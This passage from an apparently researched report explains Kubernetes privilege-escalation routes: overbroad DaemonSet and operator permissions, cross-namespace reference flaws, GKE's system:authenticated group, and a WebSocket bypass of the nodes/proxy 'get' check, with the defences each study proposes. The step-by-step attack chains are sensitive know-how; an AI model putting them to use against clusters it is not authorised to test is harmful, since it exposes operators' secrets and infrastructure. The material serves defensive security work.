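| Cilium | yes | version 1.12.0-rc2 and later |
| Calico | no | none needed |
| Weave Net | no | none needed |

Unit 42's later report says that every platform had dealt with the problem, and it describes the AKS webhook. Unit 42 published the report's Japanese edition on 27 January 2023. The two accounts are compatible because Microsoft evidently introduced the webhook in the months between them.

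One platform offered its fix only as an optional add-on, so clusters without the add-on would have kept the weakness. Unit 42 doesn't name the platform, but it may be Antrea, because Antrea's fix included a separate admission policy.

The fixes covered the paths that the study had found, and researchers soon found others. SentinelOne's *Climbing The Ladder* describes GCP-2023-047, a vulnerability that let an intruder become cluster admin by combining misconfigurations in GKE's system pods. One of the programs involved was FluentBit, a logger that GKE had run on every node by default since March 2023, according to Unit 42.

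Viossat found another case in Amazon's networking plugin. Administrators who used the plugin with Calico to control traffic between pods had to turn on an option that let the plugin's DaemonSet modify every pod in the cluster. If the cluster did not use protected labels to isolate nodes, an intruder could use this permission to take it over. Amazon told him that it did not plan a fix because a newer version of the plugin could control traffic without Calico.

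Administrators may also have to give up a feature to remove a permission. The DaemonSet in Amazon's disk storage driver can modify nodes. AWS provides a setting that withdraws this permission, but the driver can then no longer remove taints from nodes.

### Limiting a pod to its own node

In many DaemonSets, each pod needs to change only its own node, but RBAC has no rule for this. A DaemonSet creates its pods from one template, so they all share a service account. An administrator can limit the account's role to certain named nodes, but every pod can then change every node on the list. With one pod on each of 100 nodes, the pods need 100 pod-node combinations, but a shared role covering all the nodes allows 100 × 100 = 10,000.

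An administrator could replace the DaemonSet with 100 workloads, each with its own service account and role, but would have to add another workload, account and role whenever a node joined. Kubelets avoid this problem because each has its own username and the Node authorizer has special rules for them. For DaemonSets, the server would have to compare the node recorded in the pod's token with the node named in the request, which RBAC can't do.

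Kubernetes can now make this comparison outside RBAC. A talk at KubeCon (2024) described how administrators can combine improved tokens with validating admission policies, which are rules that the API server evaluates itself. The policies work like the AKS webhook but need no separate program. The RBAC role still covers every node, but the policy rejects requests for the wrong node.

Constrained impersonation, which can let a pod act only as its own node, removes the need for the broad role in some cases. But it can't give a pod permissions that the node itself lacks. A kubelet generally can't add taints to its node, so *cloud-node-manager* couldn't use this method for tainting.

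Conditional authorization is more general. *KEP-5681* (Käldström, 2025) proposes letting an authorizer allow a request on the condition that its contents meet certain requirements. The authorizer first evaluates its policy with the information it has, such as the account, verb and resource. If the missing contents could still change the decision, it returns the rest of the policy as a condition, which the API server checks during admission, when it has the contents.

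For example, suppose a policy lets a DaemonSet called *labeller* update a node only if the node is the pod's own and its taints stay the same. If a pod on node A tries to update node B, the authorizer can determine from the node name in the request that the first requirement fails, without examining the contents. If the pod tries to update node A, the first requirement holds, and the server allows the update if it leaves the taints unchanged. This policy combines the restrictions that EKS and AKS each applied separately.

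Käldström argues that conditional authorization is safer than granting too much in RBAC and refusing some of it at admission. With the older method, an administrator must activate the refusal before the grant and remove the grant before the refusal, or the broad permission is temporarily unrestricted. The limit also doesn't appear when a user asks the server what they may do. Conditional authorization can show it, although some conditions may appear only as a name that the user has to look up.

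An administrator who adopts the new method must still remove the old RBAC grant. If the new authorizer abstains when *labeller* tries to update node B, the server checks RBAC next, which would allow the request under the old role. The authorizer could also prevent this by explicitly denying the request.

Few clusters can rely on conditional authorization yet. The Kubernetes 1.37 documentation lists it as an alpha feature that is off by default. RBAC roles cannot express the conditions, so an administrator needs a separate authorizer that can return them. The proposal mentions an improved form of RBAC only as a later possibility.

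It also covers only requests that pass through admission, which excludes reads. A related feature, stable since version 1.34 according to Kubernetes' *KEP-4601* (2024), lets authorizers consider the filters in a read request, so an authorizer could allow a pod to list only the pods on its own node. But Láznička and Käldström (2026), in *SIG Auth*, note that this too requires a separate authorizer, since RBAC doesn't support it.

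These methods also make escalation graphs inaccurate when a tool reads only roles and bindings. If an admission policy limits a DaemonSet to its own node, the tool will still draw edges to every node. If a separate authorizer grants the permission, the tool will draw no edge, because no role contains that permission. To get both cases right, the tool would also have to read the admission policies and query the authorizer.

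## Excess permissions in third-party applications and operators

The 2022 study covered eight platforms, but most clusters also run applications that administrators install themselves. In *Take Over the Whole Cluster* (2023), Yang, Shen and colleagues examined all 153 projects listed by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and many programs that extend it. They flagged 51 of them, a third, because their permissions could help an intruder on one node become a cluster admin. They also found such applications at all four cloud providers they tested.

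### Three routes from one node

The attacker in this study already controls one node. Administrators have installed every application according to its official instructions and followed Kubernetes' other security advice. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all recommend running different teams' or customers' programs on separate nodes, so Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether the other nodes stay safe when one falls. They found three routes to the rest of the cluster:

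| Route | Permissions involved | Flagged projects |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | the application's DaemonSet can read secrets across the cluster | 5 |
| Through the same application | its DaemonSet can move pods, and another of its programs can read secrets or change permissions | 6 |
| Through another application | the application supplies only one of those two parts | 40 |

KubeVirt, which runs virtual machines inside a cluster, gave excess permissions to two components. Its DaemonSet, *virt-handler*, could change any node. Its operator, *virt-operator*, could list every secret in the cluster, although it needed only a few in its own namespace. An intruder who controlled one node could use *virt-handler*'s token to taint all the others, so that Kubernetes moved *virt-operator* to that node. The intruder could then use *virt-operator*'s token to read the cluster's secrets, including a cluster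 admin's token if there was one.

KubeVirt's developers fixed this by limiting *virt-operator* to certain secrets by name. But *virt-handler* could still change other nodes, so an intruder could use it to move some other application's pod. Kubewarden, a tool for enforcing policies, had a controller that could read every secret until its developers restricted it to its own namespace. Suppose that a secret elsewhere in the cluster holds a cluster admin's token, and that Kubewarden's controller starts on a node the intruder doesn't control:

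| Installed applications | Can the intruder become a cluster admin? |
|---|---|
| KubeVirt before its fix | yes |
| KubeVirt after its fix | no |
| Kubewarden before its fix | no |
| KubeVirt after its fix, Kubewarden before its fix | yes |
| Both after their fixes | no |

Developers who test their application in isolation would miss the fourth case. This case also changes what the headline figure means, because only 11 of the 153 projects (7 percent) had enough permissions for the whole chain. Another 40 were dangerous only in combination with something else in the cluster.

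Most of the chains also depend on a stored token. Yang and colleagues tested the CNCF projects on Kubernetes 1.25, which no longer creates token secrets automatically, and they note that the cluster admin's secret exists only if someone has created it.

The CNCF sorts its projects by maturity into graduated (the most mature), incubating, and sandbox (the newest). Yang and colleagues flagged 2 of the 20 graduated projects, 16 of the 38 incubating projects, and 33 of the 95 sandbox projects.

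### Dangerous permissions and unnecessary ones

Yang and colleagues define a permission as excessive if the application can work properly without it. After installing each application by hand, they used a script to search its roles for permissions that could expose secrets, change roles or bindings, or move pods. The script didn't test whether the application needed those permissions. They then tried the attacks manually, which took about three hours per application. A successful attack shows that a permission is dangerous, but the application may still need it.

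For example, they flagged the Nginx Ingress controller on Alibaba Cloud because it can list secrets. An ingress controller directs web traffic to the right service and normally reads each website's encryption certificate from a secret in that website's namespace. If the controller serves every namespace, removing its access to secrets in those namespaces could break the websites.

A dangerous permission may also be harder to exploit than it looks. The operator for OpenFeature, which lets developers switch features of a program on and off, could update any ClusterRoleBinding. Yang and colleagues write that an attacker could use this to raise the privileges of any service account, though the API server's check on bindings would normally reject such a change. OpenFeature's developers still accepted the report and limited the operator to the one binding it needed.

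The same caution applies to Amazon's *aws-node*, which is listed because its role allows it to update nodes. By then, EKS had a webhook that rejected taint changes from that account, so an intruder couldn't have used it to evict pods the way that worked with KubeVirt.

Developers of 32 of the 51 projects confirmed the reported problem, and the other 19 had not replied when the paper went to press. Ten of the 32 had changed their code, and eight of those cases received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws.

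For the cloud providers, Yang and colleagues tested only applications that customers could switch on while creating a cluster:

| Service | Applications offered | Applications flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Google GKE | 14 | 3 |
| Amazon EKS | 13 | 3 |
| Microsoft AKS | 7 | 2 |
| Alibaba Cloud ACK | 13 | 9 |

On AKS and Alibaba Cloud, some of the flagged applications had DaemonSets that could read every secret, so an intruder there wouldn't need to move any pods. All four companies confirmed the findings. Google paid a $1,337 bounty, and Microsoft said it would consider a fix in a future version as an additional layer of defence.

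### Comparing permissions with code

To decide whether a permission is unnecessary, someone has to find out what the program does with it. Gu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *EPScan*, automated this by analysing source code. Their tool, EPScan, works out which cluster resources the programs in each pod access and compares the result with the permissions that the pod's configuration requests. If *G*(*p*) is the set of permissions granted to pod *p*, and *N*(*p*) the set its code needs, then the excess is

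*E*(*p*) = *G*(*p*) \ *N*(*p*).

EPScan reports only the part of *E*(*p*) that an attacker could exploit. Its threat model gives the attacker control of a single pod but not the node beneath it, which is less access than in the 2023 study. Excess permissions may then let the attacker take over nodes, read other pods' data or stop those pods from working.

Gu and colleagues ran EPScan on 108 applications from CNCF projects and found previously unknown excess permissions in 106 pods belonging to 50 of the applications, which led to nine CVEs. That is 46 percent of the applications, compared with one third in the 2023 study. The higher share doesn't mean that applications got worse, because the two studies used different samples and looked for different attacks.

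EPScan's precision was 94.6 percent, so about one report in 18 was wrong. An administrator who acted on a wrong report could remove a permission the program needs. Precision doesn't measure how many excess permissions a tool misses, so a tool can achieve high precision by reporting only the clearest cases. The setup instructions for Gu and colleagues' code include supplying an OpenAI key, which suggests that a language model does part of the analysis. If so, results could vary with the model.

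Code analysis avoids one weakness of KIEMPossible, which can wrongly classify rarely used permissions as unnecessary. For example, a disaster recovery program's code contains the restore function even if it rarely runs, so a code analyser should count the permissions the function needs as necessary.

The opposite error is also possible, because an application's code can use a permission that a particular cluster doesn't need. CVE-2026-10840, a flaw in Red Hat's OpenShift Pipelines, involved a ClusterRoleBinding that granted too much. ZeroPath, a security company, reports that the flaw affected every installation, even those that had never turned on the scheduling feature concerned. If the code for an optional feature uses a permission, EPScan's comparison would count that permission as needed in every cluster, even though an audit log from a cluster with the feature turned off would show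 that it isn't used there.

### Comparing permissions with documentation

*OperTraitors* (Yakim, 2026) introduced OperTraitor, a tool that Palo Alto Networks released in September 2026. It collects the roles of operators in a cluster or in OperatorHub, a public catalogue. A language model then compares what each operator is supposed to do, according to its documentation, with what its permissions allow. The tool turns the difference into a risk score on a common scale, so that administrators can decide which operators to examine first.

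Yakim found abandoned operators with overly broad permissions still available in OperatorHub. He attributes the broad permissions to developers who grant wildcards so that installation goes smoothly. He also expects the problem to grow as companies adopt operators driven by AI agents, which could use permissions that today's operators don't use.

The tool also led him to CVE-2026-6389, a flaw in IBM's Turbonomic platform with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. CraftedSignal (2026), a security alert service, reports that the flaw affects a Turbonomic component called prometurbo and can give an attacker control of the whole cluster. It advises customers to upgrade.

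This is good evidence that OperTraitor can find a serious flaw, but it doesn't show that the scores are accurate. Yakim's executive summary gives no error rate. To measure one, researchers would need a set of operators whose necessary permissions they had already determined from the code or by removing permissions one at a time. They could then check whether operators with more excess permissions received higher scores. They would also need to run the tool several times on the same operator, since a language model can produce different outputs from the same input.

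Documentation is an uncertain standard for judging permissions. A manual may not mention that an operator deletes old storage volumes, so the model could mark a necessary permission as excess. It may also list support for every namespace when the code works in only one, which would make a cluster-wide permission look justified. Until someone has measured the scores' accuracy, administrators can use them to choose what to review, but they should test a narrower role in a trial cluster before relying on it.

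### An edge that appears in no role

Some operators are dangerous even without unnecessary permissions. Suppose the bookshop installs an operator that runs databases. Developers in the *shop* namespace can create a custom resource called a Database, and the operator sets up whatever it describes. Two of the resource's fields give the name and namespace of the secret that contains the database's password. The operator serves the whole company, so it can read secrets in every namespace.

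A developer who has no access to *billing* creates a Database in *shop* and enters the name of the *billing* secret that holds *ledger*'s permanent token. RBAC allows the request because the developer may create Databases in *shop*. The operator reads the secret under its own identity, which RBAC also allows, and copies the contents into the new database's configuration in *shop*. The developer reads the token there and can now act as *ledger*.

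Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Bulkhead*, call this a cross-namespace reference vulnerability. The attacker needs only ordinary access to one namespace and doesn't have to break into a container or node first. That makes the flaw especially relevant to services that give each customer a namespace in a shared cluster, such as Red Hat's Developer Sandbox.

Kubernetes' built-in resources avoid the problem, since a pod can refer only to secrets in its own namespace. Users therefore have to copy a secret into every namespace that needs it, and many developers have asked for operators that spare them this work. Chen and colleagues argue that the flaw comes from choosing this convenience over isolation.

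In a related problem, the operator changes a cluster-wide resource. Grafana and Red Hat developed an operator for Tempo, a program that traces requests through a system. If a user turned on two options in a Tempo object, the operator bound a ClusterRole to a service account in the user's namespace. The user could then act as that account and view monitoring data from the entire cluster.

An escalation graph built from roles and bindings can't represent these edges accurately. Let *P*(*o*) be the permissions of operator *o*, and *C*(*o*) the actions that a user can make it take by filling in the fields of its custom resources. A user who may create those resources gains at most

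*P*(*o*) ∩ *C*(*o*).

The roles give *P*(*o*), but *C*(*o*) depends on the operator's code. A tool that leaves out *C*(*o*) draws no edge from the developer to *ledger*. A tool that treats everything an operator's role allows as something users can make it do would report that every developer who can order a database can read every secret, even where the operator accepts references only to the developer's own namespace.

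### Measuring the flaw in 2,268 operators

Chen and colleagues searched GitHub for operators written in Go, the most common language for them, and analysed 2,268. They traced data from the fields a user fills in to the places where the code chooses a namespace or handles a cluster-wide object. They didn't count an operator that looked only in the namespace where the user had created the object, because the user already has access there.

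The analysis flagged 318 operators, or 14 percent of the total. Of these, 196 allowed references into other namespaces and 175 allowed users to influence cluster-wide objects, with 53 in both groups. Chen and colleagues checked 55 of the flagged operators by hand and found 5 false positives. If the rest had the same error rate, about 289 of the 318 would be vulnerable, or 12.7 percent of all the operators. The researchers couldn't measure how many vulnerable operators the analysis missed.

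These figures don't measure the share of clusters at risk, because every operator counts equally, however widely it is used. The consequences also vary. The most common action on a resource in another namespace was reading a secret, which 97 operators did. Whether an attacker sees the contents depends on what the operator does with them next. Reading a namespace object, which 51 operators did, usually reveals much less. In 33 operators, a user could influence the creation of a ClusterRoleBinding, which may directly give the user new permissions.

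Developers had confirmed eight vulnerabilities by the time Chen and colleagues submitted the paper, and seven had received CVEs or were about to. Five of the eight involved ClusterRoleBindings. The affected operators included products from Red Hat and NVIDIA.

CraftedSignal (2026) describes CVE-2026-73269, a flaw in the controller for ClusterCurator objects. A user with access to one namespace could create an object with a certain kind of name, and the controller would respond by creating a ClusterRoleBinding that gave the user administrative control of the whole cluster. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, researchers showed attacks on the widely used programs Kubeflow, Istio and Traefik that broke the isolation between namespaces. One attack they demonstrated led to cluster admin, according to Insinuator (2026).

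OpenFeature's developers had removed excess permissions from its operator after the 2023 study, but in September 2026 OffSeq (2026) listed a cross-namespace flaw in the same operator, CVE-2026-54495. A user who could create certain workloads could refer to feature settings in other namespaces and so obtain other customers' access tokens. The flaw's severity was only 4.3 out of 10, and single-tenant clusters were not at risk.

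Removing unnecessary permissions would not have prevented such a flaw if the operator needed its access to serve legitimate users. In the bookshop, the database operator has to read secrets in every namespace where someone might request a database. EPScan would classify the operator's permissions as necessary, and the audit log would show it using them every day.

### Checking what a request contains

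Chen and colleagues recommend that developers declare a custom resource as cluster-wide if its effects reach beyond one namespace. Ordinary users who have permissions only in their own namespace then can't create it. But this stops them from requesting their own databases, so Chen and colleagues offer an admission webhook as an alternative.

When the developer in *shop* submits the Database, the webhook reads the namespace it refers to, *billing*, and checks with the API server whether the developer may read secrets there. The developer may not, so the webhook rejects the Database before it reaches the operator. Someone who may read secrets in both namespaces can still create the same object.

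Chen and colleagues tested the webhook on six vulnerable operators with two service accounts, one with permissions across the cluster and one confined to a namespace. The webhook blocked the confined account every time and let the other through. It added an average of 4.1 milliseconds to a request that took 97.7 milliseconds without it.

The webhook checks the identity that submits the object, which may not belong to the person who wrote it. If the bookshop's developers submit their changes through a deployment tool with broad permissions, the webhook will check the tool's permissions and accept the reference to *billing*. The webhook also acts only when someone submits a change, so an existing Database keeps its reference. Administrators who install the webhook have to look for old references themselves.

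*KubeFence* presents a more general filter that restricts each application to the features its installation package uses. Many operators come as Helm charts, which are templates for Kubernetes objects with some values left for the administrator to fill in. KubeFence derives a list of permitted fields and values from the objects a chart can produce. A proxy in front of the API server rejects any request containing fields or values that aren't on the list. KubeFence also fixes certain settings at safe values, such as the one that prevents a container from running as root, even if the chart doesn't mention them.

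A chart may have too many configurations to try them all. If its settings have *k*₁, *k*₂, …, *k*ₙ options, the number of combinations is their product. KubeFence produces only as many versions as the longest list of options, max(*k*₁, …, *k*ₙ), and includes each option at least once. For settings with two, three and four options, that means 4 versions instead of 24. A field that the chart includes only for one combination could therefore be missing from the list of allowed fields, and KubeFence would block a legitimate request that used it.

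The idea behind KubeFence is based on an analysis of 49 past vulnerabilities in Kubernetes. Its developers, Cesarano and Natella, ran 6,580 of the Kubernetes project's own tests and found that only 29 reached the vulnerable code. If ordinary applications use that code as rarely, an administrator can block the features that lead to most of these flaws without affecting anyone. However, the tests are only a rough stand-in for the programs that companies run.

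They then compared KubeFence with RBAC on five applications. Out of 4,882 fields that a client could set, they counted how many each method could block without stopping the application from working:

| Application | RBAC | KubeFence |
|---|---|---|
| Nginx | 76.8% | 97.3% |
| MLflow | 79.5% | 98.9% |
| PostgreSQL | 59.5% | 96.5% |
| RabbitMQ | 75.3% | 96.4% |
| SonarQube | 20.7% | 97.8% |

The average improvement is 35 percentage points and the median is 21. SonarQube's 77-point improvement accounts for much of the average. RBAC can block a field only by denying access to an entire object type, so it works poorly for applications that use many types.

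Cesarano and Natella also inserted 15 dangerous settings, one at a time, into legitimate requests from each application. KubeFence blocked all 15 for all five applications, and RBAC blocked none. RBAC could not have blocked any of them in this test, so a comparison with Pod Security admission, which rejects several of the same settings, would have been more informative.

KubeFence added 27 to 85 milliseconds (13 to 27 percent) to the time needed to submit an application's objects. The proxy used about 86 megabytes of memory. Programs that are already running don't slow down, because their ordinary traffic doesn't pass through the proxy. Administrators must run the proxy on the control plane and make the API server refuse connections that bypass it, which customers of hosted Kubernetes services usually can't do.

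A filter like KubeFence wouldn't have stopped the last step of the KubeVirt attack. When *virt-operator* lists secrets, the request contains no object whose fields KubeFence could check, so only a narrower role can prevent it. KubeFence also wouldn't necessarily stop the developer in *shop*. If the chart allows any text in the field for the secret's namespace, KubeFence would accept both *billing* and *shop*, because it checks the form of the value but not whether the developer may read secrets in that namespace.

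## Permissions granted to every user: GKE and the built-in groups

The attacks on operators began with a user who already had access to one namespace. A single binding can give strangers that kind of access, because every cluster has built-in identities that cover people its administrators have never registered. In January 2024, Orca Security, a cloud security company, reported that administrators of about 1,300 clusters on Google's GKE had granted extra permissions to anyone with a Google account. The administrators probably thought they were granting these permissions to colleagues.

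### Three built-in identities

The API server gives requests without credentials the username system:anonymous and the group system:unauthenticated. When a client authenticates by any method, the server keeps the client's username and adds the group system:authenticated. This group includes service accounts as well as people.

By default, these permissions are limited. Someone without credentials can read a few public details, such as the server's version. Members of system:authenticated can also list the APIs the server offers and check their own permissions. Wiz, a security company, notes that GKE and Amazon's EKS both allow anonymous access by default, and that this is not a problem on its own. It becomes one when an administrator binds another role to system:anonymous or its group.

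In the earlier examples, the intruder first had to break into a container or steal a token. If such a binding lets system:anonymous create pods, the intruder only has to reach the API server over the network. The searches in KubeHound's announcement start from containers and the endpoints they expose, so they wouldn't count a path that begins with a request straight to the API server. To find such paths, an analyst would have to run another search starting from the built-in identities.

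A binding to system:authenticated is harder to judge, because the group's membership depends on whose credentials the server accepts:

| Sender of the request | Group on EKS or AKS | Group on GKE |
|---|---|---|
| The bookshop's *web* pod | system:authenticated | system:authenticated |
| An employee with access to the cluster | system:authenticated | system:authenticated |
| A stranger with a Google account | none, because the server rejects the credential | system:authenticated |

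Suppose the bookshop's administrators let system:authenticated create pods in *shop* to avoid adding developers one by one. This is a mistake on any platform, because an intruder who takes over the *web* pod can now follow the chain to *ledger* that was previously open only from *indexer*. On GKE, a stranger can follow the same chain without first taking over *web*.

### Why GKE accepts a stranger's account

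GKE accepts permissions from either RBAC or Google Cloud's own permission system, Identity and Access Management (IAM). For example, an administrator can use IAM to let someone list the pods in every cluster of a project without creating any RBAC binding. The administrator can give this permission to an ordinary Gmail address as well as to a company account. Because any Google account could be given access to any GKE cluster, GKE authenticates all Google accounts and relies on authorization to decide what each may do.

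EKS and AKS also accept identities from their providers' clouds, but Orca found that they limit authentication to defined clusters and identities. An administrator used to those services, or to self-managed clusters, could reasonably have taken "authenticated" to mean people their company had approved. The broad binding also saves work for anyone managing access for tens or hundreds of users.

Orca tried this on a temporary GKE cluster with the default settings. Without credentials, the researchers could read two public addresses, but a request for the list of APIs returned a 403 error. They then repeated the request with an access token for an ordinary Google account that had no connection to the cluster, and the server accepted it. So far they had gained only harmless information.

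The right to query one's own permissions is more useful to an intruder, because any member of system:authenticated can use it to find out what an administrator has granted to the group. In one case Orca describes, the group could read every resource in the cluster, including secrets. An intruder could therefore collect passwords and any service account tokens stored in those secrets, then act as those accounts.

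The audit log records these requests, but Orca found that it identifies the sender by a 21-digit number instead of an email address. The number stays the same when the person requests a new token, so investigators can group one account's requests, but only Google can match the number to a person.

### Counting the vulnerable clusters

Orca wrote a short Python script that looked for GKE clusters in a known block of internet addresses and kept those that had assigned custom roles to system:authenticated. In a week it scanned more than 250,000 active clusters. The results narrow quickly:

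| Clusters | Number | Share of those scanned |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned | 250,000 | 100% |
| With added permissions for system:authenticated | 1,300 | 0.5% |
| Open to immediate compromise | 108 | 0.04% |

Orca scanned 250,000 clusters and considered about one in 190 potentially vulnerable. Press reports exaggerated the problem, with The Hacker News (2024) describing as many as 250,000 clusters as susceptible. A cluster with only the default bindings lets a stranger authenticate but do very little.

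The 108 worst clusters gave every Google account at least one of the following: the *cluster-admin* role, cluster-wide permission to list secrets, or cluster-wide permission to write or delete objects. Orca found tens of clusters that granted *cluster-admin*. The other 1,200 or so clusters allowed any Google account to read various built-in resources, or to read and sometimes fully control custom resources.

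Some of those 1,200 may be just as exposed, because Orca sorted clusters by the permissions the group held directly. Full control of a custom resource can be enough if an operator acts on it. In the bookshop with the database operator, a stranger who could create a Database in *shop* could make the operator copy *ledger*'s token out of *billing*, although the stranger has no direct access to secrets or to *billing*. Orca warns that access to custom resources can be very damaging in some contexts. Counting how many of the 1,200 clusters were in that position would require calculating reachable authority for each one, which involves reading far more of the cluster than a stranger usually can.

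The count of 1,300 could be low. The permission query Orca demonstrated covers one namespace at a time, so if the script used the same query, it would have missed RoleBindings in any namespace it didn't query. The script also couldn't reach clusters whose API server accepts no connections from the internet, though a stranger couldn't attack those directly either.

Orca estimates that it scanned 2 percent of GKE clusters, which implies a total of 12.5 million. If the rest resembled the sample, 5,400 clusters (108 / 0.02) would have been open to immediate compromise. But Orca doesn't explain the estimate, and clusters in one block of addresses aren't a random sample, so the rates are more reliable than any worldwide total.

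The researchers confirmed some of the exposure by getting into several clusters. One secret they decoded contained credentials for an Atlassian product, so the damage could have spread beyond Kubernetes. They notified the owners they could identify, but they couldn't find owners for some clusters, which may have stayed open. Orca knew of no public record of a large-scale attack that used this route.

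### What Google changed

Google considers the group's membership intended behaviour and told Orca that changing it would break existing uses. From GKE version 1.28, Google blocks administrators from binding *cluster-admin* to system:authenticated. It also notifies customers whose clusters look vulnerable, and told Orca that it planned further architectural changes.

The block prevents the most dangerous single binding but addresses only the first of the three conditions that put a cluster among Orca's worst 108. An administrator can still bind a role that allows listing every secret, and a stranger who finds a powerful token among those secrets gains the same control. Orca describes the block as applying specifically to the *cluster-admin* role, so a custom role with equally broad rules might also be allowed.

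Orca accepts that Google is formally right, because customers are responsible for the permissions they assign. But it thinks a group so widely misunderstood may need a stronger response, and compares the case to Amazon's storage buckets, which customers kept accidentally making public until Amazon stepped in. The comparison is fair with respect to the cause, since in both cases a setting worked as documented but many customers expected something else.

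Administrators can avoid the problem without waiting for Google. Tenable's *4.1.10 Avoid non-default bindings to system:authenticated* reproduces benchmark guidance against any binding to the group, including RoleBindings confined to one namespace, other than the three defaults for public information, API discovery and checking one's own permissions. A scanner can easily check this rule because it doesn't need to decide whether a role is dangerous.

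To give all staff the same access, a company can bind the role to a named group instead. Google Cloud's *Configure Google Groups for RBAC* explains how to use groups that the company already maintains in Google Workspace. When an administrator removes a departing employee from the group, that person also loses access to the cluster. A company that has been relying on system:authenticated should create the new binding before deleting the old one, so that staff keep their access during the change. Strangers also keep their access until the old binding is deleted.

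### Looking at the bindings directly

Orca tested one group on one provider, from outside. In *Guarding the gates*, a Datadog study published in October, McCune and Savla (2026) searched the RBAC bindings of more than 65,000 Kubernetes clusters for dangerous permissions granted to any of the three built-in identities. Their analysis therefore also covers access that needs no account.

An analysis of bindings and a scan from outside can give different rates for the same clusters. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 clusters, 400 have an API server open to the internet. Ten of the 1,000 have a dangerous binding to a built-in identity, and two of those ten are open to the internet. Reading the bindings gives a rate of 10 / 1,000, or 1 percent, which is how often administrators make the mistake. Scanning from outside gives 2 / 400, or 0.5 percent, which is how often a stranger could exploit the mistake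 in a cluster they can reach.

The effect of a binding also depends on the provider. On EKS, binding a role to system:authenticated grants it to every pod and every approved user, which helps an intruder who is already inside the cluster. On GKE, the same binding also grants the role to anyone with a Google account. A single rate across all providers would combine these two different risks.

Rates depend even more on what counts as dangerous. In Orca's data, 0.5 percent of clusters had an added role, but only a twelfth of those were open to immediate compromise. Two studies that define "dangerous" differently could report very different rates for the same clusters.

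A sample of this kind is probably biased too. For its *State of Cloud Security* (2026), Datadog used data from customers of its monitoring and security products. If the 65,000 clusters also belong to customers, their owners pay for monitoring and may notice a bad binding sooner than other organisations, which would make the mistake look rarer than it is among clusters in general. Large customers may also run hundreds of clusters from one template, so one administrator's mistake could appear hundreds of times. Shared templates could therefore push the rate up or down. Counting affected organisations as well as clusters would help to separate these effects.

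### A binding that outlasts the mistake

Deleting a dangerous binding may not remove an intruder who has already used it. Katchinskiy, then a researcher at the security company Aqua, described a series of attacks he named RBAC Buster. The attackers exploited misconfigured API servers to create a ClusterRoleBinding that gave them full access to the cluster. They kept this access after the owner fixed the misconfiguration.

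A binding to a built-in identity could give an intruder the same opportunity. Suppose an administrator binds *cluster-admin* to system:anonymous while testing something, and forgets about it:

| Stage | Who holds *cluster-admin* through these bindings | Who can control the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| The administrator's mistake | system:anonymous | anyone who can reach the API server |
| The intrusion | system:anonymous and a new service account | anyone who can reach the API server |
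| The repair | the new service account | the intruder |

The API server checks that users already have the permissions they grant, but this check doesn't block the second binding because the intruder has every permission in the role by then. The intruder can then obtain a token for the new account and no longer needs anonymous access.

After the repair, neither a search for bindings to the three built-in identities nor Google's block would catch the intruder's binding, because it names an ordinary service account. A scanner that reads only manifests would also miss it, because the intruder creates the binding directly through the API. A graph of the running cluster would include it, but the new account could look like one more operator with broad permissions, especially if the intruder gave it a plausible name.

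Administrators who find a dangerous binding to a built-in identity need to know how long it existed and what changed in that time. If the audit log goes back far enough, it can show every role, binding and service account created during that period. Administrators also have to replace any passwords and permanent tokens that the binding exposed, because an intruder who only read secrets would have left no new binding to find.

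## The nodes/proxy permission: read access that ran commands

The verb *get* on nodes/proxy misled administrators, much as the name system:authenticated had misled them about who belonged to that group. *Get* normally allows only reading, so they granted it on nodes/proxy to monitoring programs without much worry. In January 2026, the security researcher Graham Helton showed that a program with this permission could also run commands in other programs' containers. The Kubernetes project had already told him that this was intended.

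### What the permission covers

A client with nodes/proxy can use the kubelet's API through the API server, which forwards requests to the right node, or by connecting directly to the kubelet, normally on port 10250. Much of the API is for reading data, such as pod lists and container logs. Other parts run commands in containers or open network connections to them.

By default, the kubelet allows every request that passes authentication, including anonymous ones, according to Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization*. To restrict access, administrators configure it to check each request with the API server. The kubelet then translates the request into a verb and a resource. The verb comes from the HTTP method, the part of a web request that gives its type, so GET becomes *get* and POST becomes *create*. The resource comes from the path:

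| Part of the kubelet's API | Original permission | Permission in version 1.36 |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | nodes/metrics | nodes/metrics |
| Resource statistics | nodes/stats | nodes/stats |
| The node's own logs | nodes/log | nodes/log |
| Pods on the node | nodes/proxy | nodes/pods or nodes/proxy |
| The kubelet's health | nodes/proxy | nodes/healthz or nodes/proxy |
| The kubelet's configuration | nodes/proxy | nodes/configz or nodes/proxy |
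| Containers' logs | nodes/proxy | nodes/proxy |
| Running commands in containers | nodes/proxy | nodes/proxy |

Kubernetes' *KEP-2862* (2024), the proposal behind the last column, explains why monitoring programs needed the nodes/proxy permission. Kubelets used to serve their pod list and health checks on a second port that required no credentials. Kubernetes now turns that port off by default, so many programs switched to the authenticated port, where listing pods required the same permission as running commands.

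Helton's claim that vendors had no generally available alternative was true of programs that needed the list of pods, but programs that read only metrics could have used nodes/metrics, which is older than the proposal.

### From a read to a command

An interactive command needs a connection that carries data in both directions. WebSocket, a common protocol for such connections, requires the client to begin with a GET request and then switch protocols.

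Suppose an intruder controls a monitoring pod whose service account, *metrics-agent*, has only *get* on nodes/proxy. The intruder opens a WebSocket connection to a kubelet and requests a command in another pod. The connection opens with an HTTP GET, which the kubelet translates into the verb *get*. The path for running commands has no permission of its own, so the kubelet checks with the API server whether *metrics-agent* may *get* nodes/proxy. The API server correctly allows this, the connection switches to WebSocket, and the command runs without a check for *create*. If the intruder sends the same request as a POST, the kubelet checks for *create* and rejects the request.

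Helton confirmed this on versions 1.34 and 1.35. He attributes it to two design flaws, the choice of verb and the lack of a separate permission for running commands. Fixing the verb would be enough to stop accounts that hold only *get*, but just adding a separate permission would not, because it would still accept *get* over WebSocket.

The attack requires a network connection to a kubelet and a token for an account with the nodes/proxy permission. The intruder can then run commands in any pod on any node whose kubelet they can reach, and read those pods' tokens. Unlike in the attack on Cilium, the intruder doesn't have to bring the target pod to a captured node. If the control plane's pods run on a reachable node, the intruder can take over the cluster through them.

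Administrators can restrict connections to the kubelet's port, though Helton did not test what else this might disrupt. The restriction works best against an intruder who uses a stolen token from an unrelated pod. A monitoring program that reads from the kubelet needs access to the port, so an intruder who takes over that program can use the same connection.

Even a correct check for *create* would leave some risk, because *get* was meant to expose metrics and container logs. Helton advises administrators to check these for passwords and API keys.

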